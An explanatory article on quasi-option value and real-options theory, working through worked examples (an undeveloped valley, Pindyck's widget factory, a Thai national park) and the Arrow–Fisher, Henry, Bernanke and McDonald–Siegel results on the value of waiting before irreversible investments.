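# Quasi-option value, real options and the value of waiting before irreversible choices

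## Why would anyone postpone a project that is worth doing?

Quasi-option value, from environmental economics, and real option value, from finance, both measure the benefit of delaying an irreversible step. When more information will arrive before a later choice, acting now gives up the chance to use it, and an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out that loss. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this point in 1974 about the destruction of natural places. Economists have since applied it to factories, mines and climate policy, and it now appears in arguments about how fast to deploy advanced AI.

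### The ordinary test

To judge a project, economists usually reduce each uncertain benefit or cost to a single figure, its expected value, by multiplying every possible amount by its probability and adding up the results. A coin toss that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5. Economists then discount amounts that fall in later years, which means giving them less weight, because people generally prefer to have benefits early and pay costs late. The UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), sets the discount rate at 3.5% a year after inflation for the first thirty years, so £1,000 of benefits five years away counts as £842 today.

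A project's net present value (NPV) is its expected benefits minus its expected costs, with later amounts discounted. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes the rule taught in business schools as investing when the discounted benefits at least match the cost. He calls this rule incorrect for any irreversible investment that the firm could postpone.

An irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo later, or only at a significant cost. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can make only steel. If demand for steel falls, the owner cannot use the plant for anything else, and selling it to another steel company helps little because its market value has fallen too. The money spent on the plant is then a sunk cost. *The Green Book* rightly excludes sunk costs from appraisals, because no later decision can change them. But until the owner signs the building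 contract, the money is not sunk, and the fact that signing will sink it is a reason to consider waiting.

Whether that reason applies depends on anticipated learning, which is information the decision-maker expects to receive before a later choice, without yet knowing its content.

### A valley worth 10 or nothing

Suppose someone owns an untouched valley and is planning for this period and the next. If left alone, the valley yields 5 this period and either 10 or 0 next period, with even odds, perhaps because one of its plants may or may not prove useful in medicine. Once developed, it yields 6 a period, net of the cost of development, and nobody can restore it. For simplicity, an amount next period counts as much as the same amount now.

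| Plan | This period | Next period (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Never develop | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Leave the valley, choose next period without new information | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Leave the valley, learn its value, then choose | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The ordinary test compares developing now with never developing. Developing now is worth 12 and never developing is worth 10, so the project has an NPV of 2 and is worth doing. Being able to postpone it does not help by itself. An owner who waits and learns nothing still expects 5 from the untouched valley and 6 from development, so she develops one period late and gets 11 instead of 12.

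Now suppose she finds out what the valley is worth before she chooses. If it is worth 10 she keeps it, and if it is worth nothing she develops it and gets 6. Half of 10 plus half of 6 is 8, and the 5 from this period brings the total to 13. Waiting is now worth more than developing immediately. The increase from 11 to 13 comes entirely from learning, and this difference of 2 is the quasi-option value, the value of anticipated learning given that she does not take the irreversible step now. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses a similar two-period model to show how postponing or dropping a project can be best even when its expected NPV is positive.

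Let *V* be next period's value of the untouched valley. An owner who learns nothing gets the better of two averages, max(E[*V*], 6) = max(5, 6) = 6. An owner who learns *V* before choosing gets the average of the better outcomes, E[max(*V*, 6)] = 8. By Jensen's inequality, the second value is never less than the first, whatever the numbers. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, build on this result to prove that, where the choice is between developing all of a tract and none of it, the prospect of information never makes immediate development more attractive and sometimes tips the choice against it.

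Waiting can be worthwhile even for an owner who is indifferent to risk. Every figure in the table is a plain expected value, and Fisher and Hanemann stress that their result does not depend on risk aversion, the willingness to give up some expected gain for the sake of certainty. In the valley, developing now gives 12 for certain, whereas waiting gives 15 or 11 depending on what the owner learns, so a sufficiently risk-averse owner would develop at once.

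### Taking the ingredients away

Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, trace the value of waiting to uncertainty about future profits, irreversibility, and the freedom to choose when to invest, which lets the firm learn. We can check that waiting has value in the valley only when all of these are present, counting learning separately from the freedom to delay.

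Without uncertainty, the owner has no reason to delay her decision. If she already knows that the valley will be worth 10, she leaves it alone from the start and collects 15. If she knows it will be worth nothing, she develops it today and collects 12, whereas waiting would bring 11.

If a developer cannot delay a project, the only choices are to develop now or never, and the NPV rule is correct. Pindyck makes the same point about a firm that must invest today or not at all, and notes that a firm cannot wait long when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire.

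If the owner would learn nothing by waiting, waiting is worth 11 and developing now is worth 12, so she should develop now. She should also develop now if what she would learn is too unreliable. Suppose she can get only a survey that is right with probability *a*, whatever the valley's true value. After a favourable survey the valley has an expected value of 10*a*, and she keeps it if that exceeds 6. Waiting is then worth 5 + ½(10*a*) + ½(6), or 8 + 5*a*, which exceeds 12 only if the survey is right more than four times in five. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis of environmental policy, makes explicit that delay gains nothing when no amount of time would resolve the uncertainty.

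The information also has to reach the owner without her developing the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this a very important assumption and defend it with the case of a wild perennial relative of corn, immune to several major corn viruses, that grows in a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco. A deliberate search found the plant, and clearing the land would have destroyed it. Using partly hypothetical figures, they gave preservation of the tract a one-in-four chance of any future benefit, which could be at most $6.82 billion. The average benefit was $0.76 billion, far below the $3.11 billion they expected from development. Being able to learn before choosing was still worth $0.328 billion, so a planner should develop at once only if development's immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that. The calculation is probably best taken as a demonstration, since Fisher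 and Hanemann chose the odds themselves, but it shows that waiting to learn can be valuable even when preservation looks much worse on average.

### How irreversible is irreversible?

The last ingredient, irreversibility, works differently from the others. It lowers the value of going ahead and leaves the value of waiting unchanged. Suppose the owner can restore the valley free of charge. She develops now and collects 6, learns what the untouched valley would be worth, and restores it if that value is 10. Going ahead is then worth 6 + 8 = 14, which beats the 13 from waiting. If she can't restore the valley, waiting is still worth 13 but going ahead is worth only 12. Dixit and Pindyck make this point about firms. The ability to invest later creates the option to wait, and the ability to sell up creates an opposing option to get out, which irreversibility removes.

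Restoration may also be possible at a cost. If restoring the valley costs *c*, the owner pays it only when the valley turns out to be valuable, which happens half the time, so developing first is worth 14 − *c*/2. This equals the 13 from waiting when *c* is 2. She should wait if the cost is above 2, which is what "a cost that matters" means in this example. Above 4, she would not restore even the valuable valley, because 10 minus the cost is less than the 6 she already gets from development, so development is effectively permanent.

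Real cases fall along such a scale. The OECD chapter describes gradations of irreversibility, noting that a forest that grows back on converted land may look much like the old one but have a different ecology. Metz, Farwig and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest*, measured this difference in the lowland rainforest of western Ecuador. They compared 62 plots, some still farmed, some abandoned for between 1 and 38 years and some never cleared, and counted everything from soil bacteria to trees. Within thirty years, the number of organisms and their diversity had recovered to more than 90% of old-growth levels, but the mix of species was only about 75% similar. Full recovery takes decades, and for some groups centuries. About three quarters of the surrounding landscape was still forest, so seeds and animals could return from nearby. A clearing with no forest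 near it is unlikely to recover as well.

Suppose, loosely borrowing the 75% recovery figure, that the valley can be restored immediately and for free, but is then worth 7.5 where the original would have been worth 10. Developing first then gives 6 + ½(7.5) + ½(6) = 12.75. Waiting is still better, but by a quarter of a unit instead of a whole one.

For firms, the resale value of assets indicates how reversible an investment is. Kermani and Ma, in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, collected the liquidation value estimates that American companies in bankruptcy proceedings between 2000 and 2018 had to file. In the average industry, buildings and equipment would sell for 35% of their book value (cost less depreciation), with industries ranging from over 60% in transportation services to under 10% in personal services. Investment fell more in response to uncertainty where resale values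 were lower, and the estimated response shrank to zero for assets that could be sold at full book value. This pattern is consistent with the theory, although the zero is extrapolated from a fitted relationship, and no industry's average resale value comes near full book value.

"Irreversible" can also be defined so broadly that it covers every loss. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon, for example, never gets the afternoon back. Used that way, the term doesn't distinguish one loss from another. It stays useful if it refers to the cost of undoing a choice, compared with what is at stake. This definition leaves out Sunstein's other conception, in which some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from anything received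 in exchange. A reader who holds that view will object to valuing the valley and developed land on the same scale, and no calculation of option value answers that objection.

### Waiting has a price

Waiting is better only when the later gain exceeds the immediate loss. In the valley, waiting loses 1 this period, because developed land would have yielded 6 and undeveloped land yields 5, but it adds 2 next period.

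A better project can be worth starting at once. Suppose developed land yields *D* a period, with *D* between 5 and 10 and everything else as before. Developing now gives 2*D*. Waiting and learning gives 5 this period, then an even chance of 10 or *D*, for an expected total of 10 + *D*/2. The two are equal when *D* is 6⅔, which is the investment threshold, the project value above which investing at once is better than waiting. The project fails even the ordinary test if *D* is below 5. If *D* is between 5 and 6⅔, the project is worth doing but better postponed. At 7, developing now gives 14 and waiting gives 13.5, so the owner should go ahead, even though learning would still have had some value.

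Discounting also makes waiting less attractive, because the gain from learning comes later than the income given up. With the original numbers, waiting is better only if a unit next period is worth more than half a unit today. At *The Green Book*'s discount rate of 3.5% a year, a sum due in about twenty years is worth half as much today. If the answer about the valley would take longer than that to arrive, the owner should develop now.

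Pindyck's two-period example has the same structure in dollars. A factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10% and a building cost of $800, building today has an NPV of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an NPV of $386, so the firm should wait. If the factory cost less than about $642, the firm should build immediately, because the year's revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a fall in price.

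Both examples assume that waiting costs only some income and that the project will still be available next period on the same terms. That may not hold, since a rival may enter while a firm waits, as Pindyck notes. In climate policy, according to the OECD chapter, both acting and waiting are irreversible. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, and warming that happens during a delay can no longer be prevented. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and thinks that for climate change, taking precautions now may be what preserves flexibility. The owner of the valley doesn't have to choose between these maxims, because leaving the land alone keeps every possibility open. Her decision would be harder if waiting also closed one off.

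## What did Arrow, Fisher and Henry prove?

The valley is a small version of a problem that Arrow and Fisher solved in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Economists at the time usually valued environmental damage as a single sum of money. Arrow and Fisher start from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probability as though it were fixed. They found that in certain important cases the uncertainty lowers the net benefits of the damaging activity, so an efficient policy would usually restrict it.

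Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, traces Arrow and Fisher's immediate inspiration to a 1967 article by John Krutilla, who wanted governments to protect places of natural beauty because markets give nobody a reason to provide them. Arrow and Fisher's further argument applies when destroying such a place is permanent and people will later know more about its value.

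### A forest in two periods

Dasgupta restates the model compactly. A planner controls a forest of size 1 and decides, now and again next period, how much of it to develop. Developing all of it brings a known net benefit of *B*₀ this period, after subtracting what the standing forest would have yielded. Next period, the forest proves valuable with probability *p*, in which case having developed it brings a net loss, *Bₓ* < 0. Otherwise, development brings a net gain, *B*ᵧ > 0. The planner learns which is true before choosing again. Dasgupta also assumes that next period's net benefit is positive on average, so a planner who learned nothing would develop the forest then.

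Irreversibility means that the area developed by next period cannot be smaller than the area developed today. Without this constraint, the planner could treat the two periods as separate problems. She would develop today if *B*₀ were positive, and restore the forest later if it proved valuable.

With the constraint, she has to reason backwards from next period. If development turns out to be a gain, she develops whatever is left. If it turns out to be a loss, she would like to have no development at all, but she is stuck with the area *D*₀ that she developed at the start. At a discount rate of *r*, the expected value of her plan is

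(*B*₀ + *pBₓ*/(1 + *r*)) × *D*₀ + (1 − *p*)*B*ᵧ/(1 + *r*).

Today's decision affects only the first term, so she should develop now only if *B*₀ is greater than −*pBₓ*/(1 + *r*), which is positive because *Bₓ* is negative. Even if development would bring a gain today, she should wait unless that gain exceeds the loss she expects from the case in which she would want the forest back.

Developing the valley brings 6 − 5 = 1 this period. Next period it brings 6 − 10 = −4 if the plant is useful and 6 − 0 = 6 if it isn't, with even odds and no discounting. Today's gain would have to exceed ½ × 4 = 2 to justify developing now. It is only 1, so the owner should wait.

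Like the owner of the valley, the planner in this model is risk-neutral, or indifferent to risk. The test is stricter because waiting lets her collect the gain of 6 if the plant is useless and avoid the loss of 4 if it is useful.

She could also develop only part of the valley. Benefits in the model are proportional to area, so a plan that develops a share *D*₀ today is worth 13 − *D*₀. Every acre developed early makes her worse off by the same amount, so the best choice is always all or nothing. The result can fail when benefits are not proportional to area and the planner can develop by degrees.

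### Why ignoring learning leads to too much development

Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, give a proof that does not depend on particular numbers. It compares a planner who expects to learn next period's benefits before choosing again with one who ignores that prospect and uses average benefits.

If the planner develops everything today, she has nothing left to decide, so later news is of no use to her. Developing therefore has the same value whether or not she will learn more, and in the valley that value is 12.

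If she waits, learning cannot make her worse off on average. She could always settle next period's choice in advance and stick to it whatever she heard, which would give her exactly what she would get without learning. She departs from that plan only when the news shows another choice to be better. (This is Jensen's inequality again, put into words.)

Learning therefore raises the value of waiting or leaves it unchanged, and it does not affect the value of developing. In the valley, the owner values waiting at 11 if she ignores learning and at 13 if she takes it into account. Developing is worth 12 either way, so ignoring learning leads her to develop when she should wait. Mäler and Fisher stress that the mistake goes in only one direction, because a planner who ignores learning will develop some tracts she should have kept for now but will never, for that reason, keep a tract she should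 have developed.

An irreversible project can still be justified under the proof. *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way."

### Henry's motorway

Claude Henry reached the same conclusion separately in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). His example was a motorway around Paris whose route raised the question of whether to preserve public forests. An ordinary appraisal would replace the forests' uncertain future value with its average, then choose as if that average were certain. Henry proved that doing so leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker.

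An average may describe a future that cannot happen. The untouched valley will be worth either 10 or nothing next period, which averages to 5. If it were certain to be worth 5, its owner should develop it. But if she works from the average, she overlooks the only case in which she would be glad to have kept it, when it is worth 10.

Henry's proof uses information structures. Each one specifies which possible states of the world a decision-maker can tell apart by the time she has to choose. This allows for cases between learning nothing and learning everything. Suppose the plant in the valley is equally likely to yield a major drug, a minor drug or none, making the untouched valley worth 12, 3 or 0. The average is still 5, and developing now is still worth 12.

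| What the owner will be able to tell apart | Next period (expected) | Total from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 11 |
| Some drug or none | 7 | 12 |
| Major drug, minor drug or none | 8 | 13 |

In the middle row, an owner who hears that there is some drug has a valley worth 7.5 on average, so she keeps it. Waiting is therefore worth two thirds of 7.5 plus one third of 6, which is 7. Fuller information would be better still, because she sometimes keeps a valley worth only 3. As the information improves, the best choice moves from developing now, through indifference, to waiting. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, makes the general point that someone who cannot easily change course has little use for news, so the more informative the news she expects, the stronger her reason to stay flexible.

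Economists now use "irreversibility effect", the subtitle of Henry's paper, as the name for the result that expecting to learn more makes it best to commit less to irreversible choices today. Henry's second paper, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), used "option value" where Arrow and Fisher had written "quasi-option value".

### A formula for quasi-option value

The 1974 papers left some room for argument about what exactly the new quantity was. According to Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Arrow and Fisher identified it with a reduction in the net benefits of development, while later writers treated it as the correction that would lead a planner who ignores learning to the right decision. Michael Hanemann introduced the notation that economists have used since, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept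 of option value*, analysed the concept's properties. In words, the definition is

quasi-option value = *V*(wait, learning) − *V*(wait, no learning).

For the valley this is 13 − 11 = 2. Both terms assume that the owner leaves the land alone this period, and they differ only in whether she will know more when she chooses again. In Arrow and Fisher's test, today's gain from development also had to exceed 2. Graham-Tomasi explains that the two results agree because the correction equals the expected loss in the states of the world where the owner would undo the development if she could.

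Fisher and Hanemann call the correction a "shadow tax" on development. An owner who ignores learning compares 11 from waiting with 12 from developing, and develops. If she had to pay a tax of 2 to develop now, she would compare 11 with 10 and wait. The difference of 1 is also the true advantage of waiting once learning is counted.

The correction of 2 should be added to 11, the value of a plan that leaves next period's choice open but brings no new information. Adding it to the 13 that waiting is worth would count it twice. Adding it to the 10 that the owner would get from never developing, the alternative in the ordinary test, would give 12 and suggest a tie. For similar reasons, Fisher and Hanemann agree with the economist A. M. Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit to estimate and enter in the accounts. It comes out of an analysis that handles learning properly, and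 a planner who has done that analysis doesn't need it.

In 1984 Freeman argued that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann disagree, and say he confused quasi-option value with the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative. If developed land yields 7 a period, developing now is worth 14 and waiting is worth 13.5, so the net advantage of waiting is −0.5. But waiting without learning would be worth only 12, so the quasi-option value is still 1.5.

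Quasi-option value is also never negative for risk-averse owners, provided they maximise expected utility, which means they rank plans by average satisfaction instead of average money. Such an owner can ignore any news she receives, so on average the news cannot lower her satisfaction. Her quasi-option value, measured in satisfaction, is therefore not negative, even if she is risk-averse enough to develop at once.

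It can be zero, though. If the untouched valley were going to be worth either 4 or 5, the owner would develop it next period whatever she learned, so the prospect of learning would be worth nothing to her.

### What the owner would pay to know

Quasi-option value is the most the owner should pay for research into the plant only if she has already committed to waiting. If she is still free to develop today, the research is worth the difference between the best she can do with it and the best she can do without it, which is the value of information in the whole problem. In the valley, the best plan with learning gives 13, and the best plan without learning, which is to develop now, gives 12. She should therefore pay at most 1, although the quasi-option value is 2.

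Fisher and Hanemann show in their 1989 paper that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information in the whole problem. We can see how the two compare by changing only the yield of developed land.

| Yield of developed land per period | Develop now | Wait, no learning | Wait, learning | Quasi-option value | Value of information in the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
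| 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 14 | 12 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

At a yield of 4, the owner would wait in any case, so the two values are equal. At 6, learning changes her decision, and part of its value offsets the income she gives up by not developing today. At 7, she develops at once and would never use the information, so it is worth nothing to her.

Graham-Tomasi points out that the two numbers measure different things. The value of information is how much better off the owner would be overall with the information. Quasi-option value is the error in a decision rule that leaves learning out. A government needs the value of information to decide how much to spend on surveying a forest, and quasi-option value to correct an appraisal that ignored learning.

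### Weisbrod's option value

Quasi-option value differs from the "option value" that Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. Graham-Tomasi describes Weisbrod's option value as the value people place on keeping a good available, beyond the expected value of using it, when they are uncertain about future demand or supply. Later research showed that it comes from risk aversion.

Suppose someone has an income of 81 and enjoys access to a park that is worth another 40 to her. Her satisfaction is the square root of the total. The park has an even chance of closing. Her satisfaction will be 11 if it stays open and 9 if it closes, or 10 on average. If she pays 21 to guarantee that it stays open, she has 121 − 21 = 100 for certain, and her satisfaction is again 10. So she would pay up to 21 for a guarantee with an expected benefit of only 20. The extra 1 is Weisbrod's option value. She pays it to avoid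 risk, and a risk-neutral person would pay no more than 20. There is no quasi-option value here, because she makes no later choice that new information could improve.

Weisbrod's option value can also be negative. Mäler and Fisher show that its sign depends on how the uncertain benefit varies with a person's other circumstances. Suppose now that the park will certainly close unless she pays, and that her income is 100. She doesn't know whether she will want to visit, and access is equally likely to be worth 21 to her or nothing. The expected benefit is 10.5, but she would pay only about 10.2, because buying access in advance is a gamble.

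Henry, Fisher and Hanemann all sometimes wrote "option value" for what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, so readers of the older literature have to check which concept an author means. An argument for preservation based on Weisbrod's concept requires an assumption about people's attitudes to risk, while one based on Arrow and Fisher's requires only the prospect of learning something that could change the decision.

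### A national park in Thailand

In the perennial corn example, quasi-option value came to $0.328 billion, about a tenth of the expected future benefits from development. A 1996 study by Albers, Fisher and Hanemann, which Mäler and Fisher summarise, used estimates for an actual park, Khao Yai in central Thailand. It divided the area into four plots and compared three uses for each: preservation, an intermediate use that combined more intensive gathering of forest products with small-scale shifting cultivation, and irreversible development as permanent farmland and eucalyptus plantations. The plan covered three twelve-year periods.

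Future benefits from preservation were uncertain. In the good case, the park would keep a viable population of Asian elephants and its benefits would grow by 2.5% a year. In the bad case, income from tourism would fall sharply. The good case had a probability of one half in the second period and one quarter in the third. One calculation replaced these uncertain benefits with their averages, as in the appraisals Henry criticised. The other assumed that the manager would learn the benefits for each period at the start of that period and then choose.

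Under both calculations, the best choice was to develop the first plot, the outer edge of the park, which people had already encroached on. The second plot was best preserved and the fourth put to intermediate use. The calculations differed on the third plot. Using averages, the best choice was to develop it, which would halve the local parkland, but allowing for learning, it was to preserve it. The quasi-option value was only 1.6% of the park's total value over the three periods. A correction that small can change a decision only where the competing uses are already close in value, so the result probably depends heavily on the estimates for the third plot.

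Mäler and Fisher think 1.6% is probably too low, because quasi-option value is larger when the possible outcomes are further apart, and the value of tropical forests for biodiversity and the global climate is very uncertain. If the valley were going to be worth 7 or 3 instead of 10 or 0, for example, the average would still be 5, but the quasi-option value would fall from 2 to 0.5, and the owner should develop it today.

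## How does real-options theory decide when to invest?

A firm that holds a mine, a patent or a building plot is in much the same position as the owner of the valley. It has a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make a real investment now or later. Real-options theory gives a rule for when to use that right.

In their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck double the dollar figures in Pindyck's widget factory example. The factory costs $1,600. Widgets sell for $200 now, and from next year they will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal odds. The interest rate is still 10%.

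The expected price stays at $200, so a factory built today is worth $200 for this year's widget plus $2,000 for all later ones. Subtracting the $1,600 cost leaves an NPV of $600. If the firm waits and the price rises, it pays $1,600 next year for a factory worth $3,300 and gains $1,700. If the price falls, it builds nothing. The price has a one-half chance of rising, so waiting has an NPV of $773 after discounting by a year, which is $173 more than investing now. This difference is the Dixit–Pindyck option value, the value of being able to postpone an investment rather than having to decide now or never.

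Pindyck also expresses the result as a corrected NPV test. A firm that builds now uses up an opportunity worth $773, so the factory's full cost is $1,600 + $773 = $2,373. This exceeds the factory's value of $2,200.

Pindyck points out that the firm's decision would not change if it protected itself against a fall in price by agreeing today to sell next year's widgets at $200 each. The contract gains as much when the price falls as it loses when the price rises, so building now still has an NPV of $600. Waiting helps because the firm can avoid spending $1,600 on a factory that turns out to be worth $1,100, and no contract on the price of widgets can recover that money.

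If the price will again rise or fall by 50% next year, the firm should build now when widgets sell for more than about $249 today. At that price, the factory is worth about 1.7 times its cost.

### Only bad news counts

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a rule for any irreversible project. A firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the firm will learn next period that the investment was a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake.

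For the factory, delay loses $200 of sales but lets the firm pay the $1,600 a year later, which saves $145 in present value. The cost of delay is therefore $55. There is an even chance that the price will fall and leave the firm with a factory worth $500 less than it cost, or $455 less in today's money. Half of $455 is $227, far more than $55, so the firm should wait. (The gap is the same $173 as before, apart from rounding.)

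The favourable price of $300 does not enter this calculation. If the price could rise to $600 instead, building now would have an NPV of $2,100 and waiting would be worth $2,273. Waiting is still better by $173, because a firm that waits can still build the factory if the price rises, and misses only the first year. But if the high price is $300 again and the low price is $150 instead of $100, building now is worth $850 and waiting $795, so the firm should build.

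In the 1983 published version of his paper, Bernanke called this the "bad news principle". Given what a project earns now, only possible bad news affects whether to wait. How good the good news might be affects what the opportunity is worth, but not when to take it. A project with a large NPV may therefore be worth postponing while one with a small NPV is worth starting today. Bernanke notes that the principle applies even to people who enjoy gambling.

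Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, extends the result to profits that move up or down every period. Changes that affect only profits above the investment threshold do not move the threshold. A tax on very high profits, for example, lowers a project's value but gives the firm no reason to delay it. *Practical guide to real options in discrete time* likewise finds that the threshold depends on how low prices may go.

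Bernanke wanted to explain why investment sometimes collapses across an economy. In one of his examples, energy exporters form a cartel, and nobody in an importing country knows how long it will last. Firms there can build machines that save energy or machines that use a lot of it. Either kind looks better than leaving the money idle, but a firm cannot convert one kind into the other, so investment can fall sharply while firms wait for the cartel's future to become clearer.

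### When uncertainty never ends

The uncertainty about the factory disappears after a year. Most prices keep changing, so a firm that waited for them to settle would never invest. McDonald and Siegel solve this harder problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, final version 1986). Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. As with Henry's motorway, the damage would be permanent, so the benefits have to exceed the costs by some margin. They calculate how large that margin should be.

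In the simplest version of their model, a firm can pay a fixed cost *I* at any time to get a project worth *V*. The value *V* follows a geometric Brownian motion, which is also the usual model of a share price:

d*V* = α*V* d*t* + σ*V* d*z*.

Here α is the average growth rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change. The term d*z* is a random shock, drawn from a normal distribution and independent of earlier shocks. The firm knows what the project is worth today but can't be sure of its future value. The range of likely values widens over time and is roughly twice as wide after four years as after one.

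Waiting means forgoing the income a finished project would earn. The payout rate, δ, is a year's income as a share of the project's value. In Pindyck's example, the owner of an apartment building collects rent, while someone who has only the option to build collects nothing. If investors are risk-neutral, the payout rate and the average growth rate of the project's value, α, must add up to the interest rate, so *r* = α + δ.

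### Deriving the threshold

Let *F*(*V*) be the value of the option when the project is worth *V*. The option pays no income, so while the firm waits, its value must grow on average at the interest rate. Pindyck shows that this requires

½σ²*V*²*F*″ + (*r* − δ)*VF*′ − *rF* = 0.

The first term is the gain from volatility, which arises because a rise in *V* adds more to the option's value than an equal fall takes away. The middle term is the gain from average growth in *V*, and the last is the return the firm requires.

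The equation has solutions of the form *F* = *AV*ᵝ, where β satisfies

½σ²β(β − 1) + (*r* − δ)β − *r* = 0.

This equation has one root above 1 and one below 0. The negative root would make the option most valuable when the project is worthless, so β must be the root above 1. Two conditions then determine the constant *A* and the threshold *V*∗ at which the firm invests.

The first condition is value matching, *F*(*V*∗) = *V*∗ − *I*. At the threshold *V*∗, the option the firm gives up by investing is worth exactly the project's value minus the cost of building it.

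The second condition is smooth pasting, *F*′(*V*∗) = 1. At the threshold, an extra dollar of project value adds a dollar to the value of the option, just as it adds a dollar to the gain from investing. If the two slopes differed there, the firm could do better by choosing a different threshold. In Maoz's economic interpretation, if the firm waited for a slightly higher value, the income it would lose in the meantime would just offset what it would save by paying the cost later, or never.

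With *F* = *AV*ᵝ, smooth pasting becomes β*AV*∗ᵝ⁻¹ = 1. Multiplying both sides by *V*∗ gives β*AV*∗ᵝ = *V*∗. By value matching, *AV*∗ᵝ equals *V*∗ − *I*, so β(*V*∗ − *I*) = *V*∗, and therefore

*V*∗/*I* = β/(β − 1).

McDonald and Siegel get the same answer by weighing the size of the gain against the wait for it. A dollar received when the project first reaches *V*∗ is worth (*V*/*V*∗)ᵝ today. A higher threshold brings a larger gain, but the gain comes later and is less certain. Suppose β is 2 and the project is now worth exactly its cost of 100. A plan to invest at 150 would yield a gain of 50, which is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22, today. A plan to invest at 200 is worth 25, and a plan to invest at 300 is worth about 22 again. The best threshold is 200, as the formula gives.

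### Twice the cost

If the interest rate and payout rate are both 4% and volatility is 20%, the equation for β reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so β = 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm should invest. At a volatility of 40%, β is about 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost.

Neither volatility is extreme. McDonald and Siegel put the yearly standard deviation of stock market returns at 20%, and Pindyck considers 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. Under the ordinary test, a project worth exactly its cost is just acceptable, but in this example its owner should wait, because the option to invest later is worth a quarter of that cost.

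Waiting for the threshold can also mean never investing. If a project is worth its cost today and its value doesn't grow on average, it has only a 50% chance of ever being worth twice its cost. At a volatility of 40%, its chance of ever reaching the threshold is about 27%.

Higher volatility makes the option more valuable but also gives the firm more reason not to use it. Pindyck sees this in the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and future prices seemed less certain. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to drill, but spent less on developing them. This fits the theory, though a single episode is weak evidence. McDonald and Siegel add that if a project's value moves with the stock market, higher volatility also makes risk-averse investors demand a higher return, which can outweigh the gain in the option's value.

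### A higher cost of delay

The threshold falls quickly as the payout rate rises. The table gives *V*∗/*I*, the minimum ratio of a project's value to its cost that justifies investing, at an interest rate of 4%.

| Volatility | Payout rate 2% | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

If a project paid out nothing, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest. If the payout rate is very high, the firm in effect has to choose between investing now and never investing, so the ordinary NPV rule is correct.

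Part of the premium in the 2% column comes from growth rather than uncertainty. A project that pays out 2% when the interest rate is 4% grows by 2% a year on average, while the cost of building it stays the same. Even a firm that could foresee the future perfectly would wait until the project was worth twice its cost. In the 4% column, average growth is zero, so the whole premium comes from uncertainty.

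The opportunity may also vanish while the firm waits. McDonald and Siegel's example is an inventor whose product becomes worthless when someone else introduces a better one. They prove that a constant chance of such a loss has the same effect as raising the interest rate by that amount. In the example with a threshold of twice the cost, a 10% chance each year would lower the threshold to about 1.5 times the cost. Their calculation treats the chance as fixed, though a real competitor may respond to what the firm does.

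### Options on shares and options on factories

The problem has the same mathematics as a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. In *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, Pindyck (2005) compares the completed factory to the share, the cost of building it to the fixed price, and its cash flow to the dividend. Someone with a call option on a share that pays no dividend loses nothing by waiting, and so never uses the option before it expires. Financial options usually expire within months, but an option to build a factory may never expire.

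The comparison is useful because an opportunity can be valued from market prices. In his 1990 paper, Pindyck values the option to build the factory by combining it with a short sale of widgets. Suppose the firm borrows 8.5 widgets, sells them, and must buy them back next year. If the price rises, the option is worth $1,700 and the widgets cost $2,550. If it falls, the option is worth nothing and the widgets cost $850. Either way, the widgets cost $850 more than the option is worth, so the combination carries no risk and must earn the ordinary 10% interest. After allowing for the $20 per widget that a lender would charge, the option is worth $773, the same as before.

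The method requires a traded asset whose price moves with the project's value. Pindyck notes that a new product unlike any existing one may have no such asset. The firm can still calculate a threshold by choosing a discount rate, but identifying the correct rate requires strong assumptions about attitudes to risk. Public decisions have a similar problem. McDonald and Siegel point out that a government cannot sell a claim on the future benefits of the Everglades canal, so the *V* in its calculation is only its analysts' best guess.

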